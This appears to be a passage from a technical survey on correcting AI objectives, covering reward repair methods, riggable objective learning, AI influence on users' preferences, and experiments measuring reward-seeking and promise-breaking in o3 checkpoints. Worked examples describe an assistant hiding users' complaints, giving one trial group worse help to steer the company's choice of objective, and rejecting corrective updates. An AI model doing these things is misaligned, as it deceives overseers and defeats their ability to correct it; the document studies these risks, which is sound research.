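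One shortcut, called wide-sense dual control, chooses only the next action. It starts from the future that seems most likely and estimates how small departures from it would change the total value. The result has three parts: the value if the best guess is right, an adjustment for uncontrollable shocks, and a loss from remaining ignorance, which an informative action reduces. Walters used this method to decide when to probe and in which direction. It favored trying higher numbers of spawners if past numbers had been low and steady, and lower numbers if they had been high and steady.

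The method is least reliable when uncertainty is large, because the most likely future may be nearly meaningless. It can also underestimate how much the manager would learn without probing, and so lead to unnecessary probes. Bond adds that when learning is included in the value of an action, that value can have several peaks, so a search that only climbs from its starting point may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

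Péron and colleagues replace the random future with its average and solve that simpler problem. They apply the solution for a short time, then solve again from the new state and belief. This roughly matched dynamic programming on small problems, and it remained workable when the controller managed several systems at once.

Parsi and colleagues' controller instead predicts how its next input would narrow the range of possible models, then minimises the worst-case cost within that narrower range. One active version ended with about as much overall uncertainty as the passive one, but less about the parameter that affected performance most. Choosing an input took about 0.9 to 1 second, compared with 0.04 seconds for the passive version. That delay could matter for a fast machine, but not for an overseer who revises an objective once a week.

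Walters advises first checking whether probing could be worthwhile in principle, then using a rough method to find the direction and approximate size of a useful change. The manager should then discuss the options with the people they would affect, and calculate the best experiment precisely only if they agree that better long-term results are worth the disturbance.

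## Algorithms that repair a reward function by choosing what to compare

Calculating the best experiment becomes unmanageable with more than a few unknown parameters, and a learned reward function can have a million. Researchers therefore use simpler rules to choose which behaviours a person should compare.

### Repairing a proxy in rounds

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the proxy objective that the overseer wrote and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. It also needs a *reference policy*, which is some existing way of acting, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

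1. Train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to score as well as possible on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Run that policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Pair every run of one with every run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers collected so far.

The fit minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{D} \log P(\tau_{\text{better}} \succ \tau_{\text{worse}}) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

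Here $\tau$ is a complete run and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over it. $D$ contains all the pairs, $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way the person did, and $D^-$ contains the rest.

- The sum over $D$ is small when the corrected reward predicts the person's choices.
- The $\lambda_1$ term penalises any correction to runs that the proxy already ranked correctly.
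- The $\lambda_2$ term deals with pairs that the proxy got wrong. The fit could raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one. Penalising the first option makes it favour the second.

The last term reflects the view that reward hacking happens mostly because proxies assign too much reward to something. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough data can outweigh that view.

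We can adapt two small examples from the paper to the company's assistant. Suppose the assistant can respond to a flawed plan in four ways, and the company uses an old scripted assistant as its reference. The company knows the proxy scores but not the true values.

| Response | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter the user | 10 | 2 |
| Warn about the flaw | 8 | 9 |
| Follow the script (reference) | 5 | 5 |
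| Ask about the user's goals | 4 | 12 |

In the first round the assistant flatters users, and testers prefer the script. The fit lowers the score for flattery below 5, and the assistant starts giving warnings. One comparison is enough because the method tests the behaviour the proxy is about to reward. With 1,000 possible responses, a method that compared two at random would need about 500 comparisons on average to test flattery.

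### When the repair stops too early

In the second round, testers prefer the warning to the script. The proxy already ranked them that way, so this comparison changes almost nothing. The assistant keeps giving warnings, worth 9, and never asks about users' goals, which would be worth 12.

Whether this can happen depends on a setting called $C_1$. At $C_1 = 0$, PBRR always compares the policy that currently looks best with the reference policy. This is close to passive updating, since nobody works out what could be learned from a comparison before making it. The reference policy provides a comparison group, but a wrong reward function can still fit every comparison the method makes.

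With $C_1$ at 1 or more, PBRR is closer to active probing. It first lists the policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. It then measures how much a comparison of two policies could teach:

$$f(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \lVert \phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2) \rVert_{V^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ lists the average features of a policy's behaviour and $V$ records which differences earlier comparisons have covered. The value is high when two policies differ in ways that people have seldom judged. PBRR falls back on the pair with the highest value if either of its usual two policies is no longer on the list, or if $C_1$ times their value does not exceed the highest one. At $C_1 = 2$, for example, it keeps the usual comparison only if that is more than half as informative as the best available. In the assistant's case, the fallback would sooner or later test the question about goals.

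This is still simpler than a value-of-information calculation. PBRR considers only policies that might turn out best, so the answers can help it choose a policy, but it does not weigh what it would learn against the loss from running two possibly poor policies.

With the fallback, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds, grows roughly in proportion to $C_1\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow a standard formula. In three tiny simulated worlds with 729 possible policies each, regret over 50,000 rounds grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For this test the researchers set the margin of uncertainty far below its theoretical value, because too wide a margin never rules out any policy.

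In larger problems nobody can list the policies that might still be best, so the main experiments used $C_1 = 0$. The regret guarantee does not cover this setting, but a weaker theorem does. Under that theorem, if people compare every pair of runs without error, then once the policy stops changing it is at least as good as the reference. The assistant that settles for warnings meets this guarantee, since its 9 is more than the reference's 5.

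### Results on four simulated tasks

The experiments used four tasks in which training on the proxy leads to reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it produces | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 |
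| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons, with some random error. The experiments tested PBRR against methods that learn a reward from scratch, methods that learn a correction in other ways, and methods that keep the policy close to the reference.

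After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every other method except in the traffic task, where it tied with a method that learns from scratch. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks and 12,482 in the pandemic task. Over nine repetitions, PBRR beat every other method by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of each task except traffic, and no other method beat it by a significant margin after the first comparisons.

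The tomato task shows why some of the competing methods failed. One learned a correction to the reward only from comparisons among its own policy's runs. Because that policy headed for the sprinkler, the runs differed only in the few tomatoes along the way. The method raised the reward for those tomatoes, and its policy never visited the others. Another method learned a reward from scratch, using 1,800 comparisons in which visiting more tomatoes was better. The resulting reward treated standing on a tomato square as good in itself, so the robot stayed on one.

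PBRR depends more on the proxy reward than on the reference policy. Using a random reference policy barely changed the results, but with a random proxy reward, PBRR did not come close to the best performance in the tomato task. Doubling the noise in the comparisons also worsened its performance in that task. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient worse off, because the repair had removed only the flaws that the shorter training could expose.

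### Choosing comparisons for language models

Companies that train language models on people's preferences also have to choose which answers to compare. A popular approach is optimism, which favours answers that might be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this approach can waste comparisons. In their example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. An optimistic method that misses the good answer early stays uncertain how the other two compare with it, so it keeps favouring them. Because it draws both answers in each comparison from the same model, it ends up comparing the two bad answers with each other. With a probability of at least 16%, it stays at least 0.5 below the best result for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest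 possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the original model. At a ratio of 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing every new answer with a fixed reference does not always help. Suppose two answers are worth 10 and 8, and the reference nearly always gives an answer worth 0. Both good answers beat the reference's answer more than 99.9% of the time, so the results give almost no information about which is better. PBRR at $C_1 = 0$ also uses a fixed reference, but it probably avoids this problem in its benchmarks because the proxy already ranks much of the good behaviour correctly, and the comparisons are needed only to find behaviour that the proxy overrates.

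Li and Yan instead compare each version of the model with the previous one, so the standard rises as the model improves. For small $\beta$, their bound on regret grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The proof covers a simplified setting with no prompts and a fixed list of answers.

The practical gains can be large. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Their method can adjust the model after every 64 comparisons, and it uses estimates of uncertainty about the reward to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 comparisons, all between answers from the original model. Earlier work had reported two- to fivefold savings. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers expect their method to achieve with a million comparisons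 what the standard method would achieve with a billion.

Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The frequent updates also contributed, as did a small constant added to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, took the place of human evaluators. The result therefore shows how fast a system can learn what an evaluator prefers, but not whether those preferences match what is good for users.

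### Caution instead of comparison

An optimizer that is unsure of its objective can also avoid whatever it is unsure about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave an early version of this idea. Like He and Dragan, they treat the designer's proxy as evidence about the true objective. If $\tilde w$ is the proxy and $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour it produces in training, then

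$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big),$$

so a designer with true objective $w^*$ is more likely to pick a proxy that works well in training. Here $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at this.

In one test, a designer writes a proxy reward function for a robot using maps of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the proxy provides no evidence about that weight. The robot then picks the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible objectives. Suppose crossing an unknown square saves 3 points and the square could be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. Crossing gains 3 on average but loses 7 in the worst case, so the robot goes around. In the experiments, this kept the robot out of the lava far more often than following the proxy did.

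But the robot would also avoid the square if it held a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, and it never learns what the square held. Passive updating already fails to correct excessive pessimism, and worst-case planning adds to it. The researchers expected that using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer further questions would be key to solving the problem.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the appeal of uncertain actions without ruling them out. The method scores an action as

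$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is its estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several learned estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human raters. The weights used in the experiments reduce the denominator to $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. An action with an estimated value of 10 and a total disagreement of 1.5 then scores 4, and loses to one that everyone agrees is worth 5.

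On a grid with three trap squares that give 4 points a visit but are bad under the true objective, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over 100 episodes. The average reward per episode fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha presents this as the intended result of avoiding traps, but the agent seems to have achieved little else. Its remaining trap visits earned about 11 points an episode, and using all 80 steps subtracts 8. With an average of only 1.2, the agent could not have regularly collected the 10 points at the goal.

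The method assumes that a proxy is most wrong where estimates or raters disagree most. The experiment met this assumption by design, because one of the three simulated raters was much more erratic at the traps than elsewhere. That doesn't explain the whole effect, since in a smaller grid, discounting by the disagreement among learned estimates alone cut trap visits from 16 to 4. But discounting by either kind of disagreement wouldn't protect the company if its raters all enjoyed flattery and the learned estimates agreed with them.

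### An agent that vets its own updates

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), the agent decides which experiences to learn from. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, it trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then predicts how well each copy would do, judging both by its current estimate of what is valuable. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

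In one task, an agent should push a box upwards, but one square wrongly gives 5 points, and using that square repeatedly pushes the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from those points neglects the box and scores worse, so the agent discards the experience. Across seven simulated tasks, agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the three robot-control tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

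The check can protect a good objective or entrench a bad one, depending on the estimate it starts from. If the estimate of each copy's true performance is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the comparison is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. So the agent always rejects an experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. These guarantees are weak when $\varepsilon$ is large.

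The agent needs early data without hacking to get a good first estimate. Without such data, the check made no difference. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated first estimate can entrench bad preferences, and that the check will not stop a hack that the agent already values. They mention a boat-racing game in which an agent collects bonus items instead of following the course, which the check would allow if the agent had learned to value the items. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model learned from the early data worked as well as training on the true reward, so the check mattered in only two.

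The tests did not include an overseer who changes the objective, and the check could be a serious obstacle in that case. When the company cuts the approval weight, it wants the assistant to start mentioning flaws, but by the old estimate, mentioning them still loses more reward than it gains. An assistant that checked its updates this way could reject the experiences meant to correct it. The company would need a way to replace the estimate directly, without the assistant's approval.

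### From simulated runs to real consequences

All of these results come from simulations or from a model that stood in for human raters. In those settings, the overseer can repeat runs from a similar starting point and have an evaluator judge each complete run, which is usually not possible when the consequences are real. In PBRR's pandemic task, the 6,241 comparisons in each round come from 79 runs of each of two policies, or 158 simulated pandemics, whereas a government managing a real pandemic gets only one run. The runs that expose a flaw also include the bad behaviour, which is harmless in a simulator but could hurt people outside it.

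The company could borrow the method's contrast with a reference policy by keeping the scripted assistant for a random group of users and comparing refunds or later outcomes between the two groups. But this would yield one noisy difference between averages every few months, not thousands of judgments about particular conversations.

The difference in refund rates would also give little information about what to correct. PBRR adjusts the reward for individual steps but has to infer those adjustments from judgments of whole runs, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this causes some of the noise in their results. A difference in refund rates might be enough to adjust one number, such as the approval weight, but it could not train a neural network to recognise which remarks caused the damage.

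## When the AI influences what the overseer learns

An optimizer might act to influence which objective it is given next, whereas a salmon stock responds to a harvest rule without trying to influence next year's rule. If the company picks its assistant's next objective by looking at results, and the assistant scores better under some objectives than under others, the assistant can gain by shaping those results.

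### A child asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its objective while pursuing it. In the main example, a child needs to learn whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child's only decision is which parent to ask, and the child adopts that parent's answer as the objective. Success is easier in banking, so the child earns a reward of 10 with the banker objective and 1 with the doctor objective.

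How much that decision matters depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer, each parent independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

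If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals which career is right. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing the parent, and a child who wants the higher reward asks the mother. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't raise the chance of hearing "banker". But the parents disagree half the time, and then the career depends on which parent the child asked.

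### The two definitions

Let $h$ be a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment and $\xi$ the agent's initial probabilities for the environments. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, and for every $R$ and $h$

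$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The right objective depends on facts about the world that the agent cannot change, and the history is only evidence about those facts.

The child with independent parents fails this test. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking after hearing from the mother, but certain of medicine after hearing from the father. A rule $\eta$ would have to make both careers the right one in the same world, which is impossible.

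The weaker property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions that the agent might have learned after history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. This means that nothing the agent does can shift the objective it should expect to end up with. Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule behave in the same way.

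Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected objective. This substitute can look strange, as in the example of the child with independent parents. In the world where both parents say "banker", one version rewards 1.5 times success as a banker minus 0.5 times success as a doctor.

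### A reversed coin flip

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's objective is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the objectives without swapping the sides, so that it would play white with the objective "black wins" or black with the objective "white wins". The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the objective "white wins" whether or not it makes the swap.

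The agent will still make the swap, because it then plays white when its objective is for black to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The average objective is unchanged, but the agent does the opposite of what the designers wanted in every game.

### Choosing what is worse under every objective

Riggable processes allow a stranger kind of failure. In a variant of the earlier example with parents who are certain to disagree, asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right.

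| Choice | Value under the banker's objective | Value under the doctor's objective | Objective the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's |

Asking the father is better under both objectives. But the child compares the 9 it would get under the banker's objective by asking the mother with the 1 it would get under the doctor's objective by asking the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

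They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it acts optimally. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A particular riggable process may therefore never lead to this behaviour, although another with the same structure and different rewards would.

### The counterfactual remedy

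Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, and illustrate it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its objective. If the agent is instead told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from the note about what people would have written.

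Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the right objective in each environment as the one that the default policy would have led the agent to learn:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The test used a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half. The default policy goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

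| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same thing, either answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

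In the top row, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because only asking her makes the banker's objective official. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because half of the money's value still counts as long as it doesn't ask. This avoidance is the most worrying behaviour for an overseer, because the agent does well by its own estimate only by preventing a correction it could foresee.

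Under this remedy, the company's assistant would pursue the objective the company would have set after running some default assistant instead. The choice of default would determine which lessons the company keeps. If the default is no assistant, the company would never have thought to ask about users who drop their plans, so the remedy would discard that lesson. If the default is the old scripted assistant, the company would keep only what it could have learned from the script. The assistant would also have to predict what the company would have concluded, whereas in the grid the mother's answer was always available.

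Armstrong and colleagues concede more generally that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This applies to an overseer who revises an optimizer's objective while it acts. An overseer who knew precisely how the optimizer affected the evidence could in principle correct for that influence, but would first have to discover how it worked.

### People who change under the system's influence

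In the child's case, the parents' answers were fixed in advance, but a system that talks to its users can also change what they want. Even a perfect record of their wishes may then not be enough to judge whether the system has served them well.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a person by a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions affect which state comes next. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every state the person could reach.

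Take their example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Total for three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | +100 |
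| Bob's at the end | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to judging each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, since every click reflects the user's current state. Such a system has an incentive to influence Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains then outweigh the initial loss.

Fixing the standard at the start avoids that incentive, but it can lock in a preference the person would have outgrown. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns, and then encourages those patterns.

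We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. If Bob started out hating exercise and came to love it, the same table would describe a success.

The claim that an outcome improved is therefore incomplete until the overseer specifies whose preferences are the standard, and at what time. Suppose approval of the assistant rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the company changes the weights. Users may be getting better help, or they may have come to enjoy flattery that they would once have refused. The company could ask new users what they want before they use the assistant and again later, and claim a clear improvement only if the result is better by both sets of answers.

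That rule would leave many cases undecided. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each definition either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. In many settings, the overly cautious definitions make doing nothing the only optimal choice.

### Trained models that follow the grader

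Recent experiments on language models study a related tendency called *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. If a model could cheat on a programming test but holds back because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves as the overseer wanted, so the overseer can't tell from results alone whether it is seeking reward or simply doing the task.

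To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They used four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The procedure had three steps:

1. Make two copies of a version and train both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy reads that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy reads the reverse.
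2. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
3. Measure how much more often double quotation marks appear when the grader is the one said to prefer them.

The documents always contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preferences, models seemed to infer that everyone shared them, so the researchers couldn't tell which party a model was trying to satisfy. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is one reason the preferences are described in training documents rather than in the task.

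Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed little over the run.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

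| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it much less honest. The fall to 9% was a much larger change, and it suggests that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

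The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on tests. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in that version and 33 in the original. The difference was much smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, with a shift of 15 points in a cheating version and 2 in the original.

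It is uncertain how far this extends to other models. The trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

The o3 result is encouraging for an overseer because a reward-seeking model may respond very well to a corrected objective wherever it expects somebody to check. It is also troubling because that improvement is weak evidence of how the model behaves where it expects no check. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward in particular settings. The experiments do not show a model acting now to change a later objective, which rigging over successive revisions would require.

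### How such tendencies spread in training

Models don't need to plan anything for a tendency to spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a way of predicting this from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of a model's attempts, and those attempts score $\bar{A}$ above the average on a standardised scale, then one batch of training strengthens the behaviour by

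$$\Delta\theta = k \, p \, \bar{A},$$

where $k$ is a constant of the training method. A behaviour in 1% of attempts needs ten times the advantage of one in 10% to gain as much. The developers found that this predicted the changes during reinforcement learning better than the starting frequency of each behaviour alone.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) generalises the question. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups.

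An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A model can learn a separate habit for each task, or it can learn to work out what each task's grader rewards. Training on a single task often favors the habit, but with many tasks, practice at working out what one grader rewards may help with the next. Given enough variety, this can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at first. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

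An overseer who keeps revising the objective adds this kind of variety. When the approval weight changes, habits suited to the old weight lose their value, but skill at working out the current weight remains useful. Frequent correction might therefore favour reward-seeking, though this is an extrapolation from the toy model, not a result reported in the post.

### When the optimizer gains from steering a revision

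The Beam equation includes only the scores in the current batch. If training credits the assistant for one conversation at a time, the assistant gets no extra credit for behaviour that would bring benefits only after the company's next revision. The optimizer has an incentive to steer revisions when its choices take account of what happens after those revisions.

Suppose the assistant scores 10 a month under its current objective. Accurate results would lead the company to adopt a new objective, under which the assistant would score 6. The assistant could instead talk unhappy users out of reporting problems, which would lower its score by 1 point in the first month but keep the current objective in place.

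| Months that count | Honest results | Hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 19 |
| 3 | 22 | 29 |

The assistant stays honest if it maximises each month's score separately, but not if it looks two months ahead. This calculation assumes the assistant cares about its score under whichever objective is in force. An assistant that judged the future by its current objective might also resist the change of objective, because the new one would make it act in ways that score badly under the current one.

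Shortening the horizon therefore helps, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create other incentives for influence. Some distortions also raise the score immediately. If the company scores only the conversations that users rate, an AI can raise its score by asking only satisfied users for ratings, which biases the company's evidence as a side effect. Cursor's coding agent did not need to consider the next revision to learn that asking clarifying questions would help it avoid a penalty. A model that has learned to reason about graders in general could also start considering the next revision, even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

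Random assignment makes groups of users comparable, but it doesn't stop the assistant from treating them differently to influence the result. Suppose the company randomly assigns users to approval weights of 0.2 and 0.4. If the assistant did its best in both groups, 12% of plans would fail at 0.2 and 16% at 0.4. But the assistant finds it easier to score well at 0.4, and it can tell which group a user is in. If it gives the 0.2 group less help until 18% of their plans fail, the company will choose 0.4 because of a real difference in failure rates that the assistant caused.

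The company could remove that incentive by drawing the next weight at random and ignoring the results, but then it could never use results from deployment to correct the objective. The random draw would also fail to remove the incentive if the assistant could tamper with how the draw is applied, as the chess player does. A better option may be to train a separate copy on each weight and give neither copy credit for anything that happens after the trial.

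If an independent group surveys a random sample of users six months later, the assistant can no longer choose who answers. But it can still treat the people in the sample differently if it can guess who they are, and it can still change what users want before the survey. The survey may also become less informative once the company starts rewarding the assistant based on the results.

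## Experiments whose harm cannot be undone

At worst, the company's trial of an approval weight of 0.8 gave its users one bad period, after which the company returned to 0.4. Some harms can't be undone by returning to an earlier setting. An overseer who learns only from consequences discovers such a harm by causing it, and may then be unable to use what they learned.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

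Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must carry to keep a very capable optimizer from causing a catastrophe. They consider objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them. Their definition of catastrophe rests on two reference values:

- The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best expected result of acting with no knowledge of the world or of the true objective. A robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, so the world stays about as good as it was.
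- The *primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best expected result of pursuing an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of how the world works. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the right images.

Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two. Theorem 1 states that if a proxy keeps a fully informed optimizer above the threshold, the information it carries about the true objective is at least

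$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and $\bar\sigma$ is the spread of results under an arbitrary objective.

In the simplest case in the paper, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and the $\bar\sigma$ term can be dropped. Suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, that acting without knowledge turns out safely 90% of the time, and that the threshold is 50%. Then

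$$D = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

If each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the proxy must carry at least 2,330 bits. A tester's choice between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so the company would need at least 2,330 comparisons to do no worse than the threshold, while random behaviour would do better than the threshold without any comparisons.

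Imagine that the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The optimizer will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. $D$ is the information needed for one group, and $1/p$ is the number of groups. Making safe outcomes 100 times rarer would raise $D$ only to 5.6 bits, but making each outcome 100 times harder to attain would raise the whole bound a hundredfold, to 233,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

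These figures depend heavily on how far a lesson about one outcome carries over to others. Theorem 1 assumes that nothing carries over, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next. Theorem 2 allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and $p$ becomes the chance of attaining anything in a group. If some group were attainable half the time, the bound in the example would fall below 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are usually attainable or unattainable together, which would keep the bound large. They also assume that the range of attainable outcomes provides no evidence about what people want. That seems too strong, because the present world is attainable and people have long arranged it to suit themselves.

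### Limited capability

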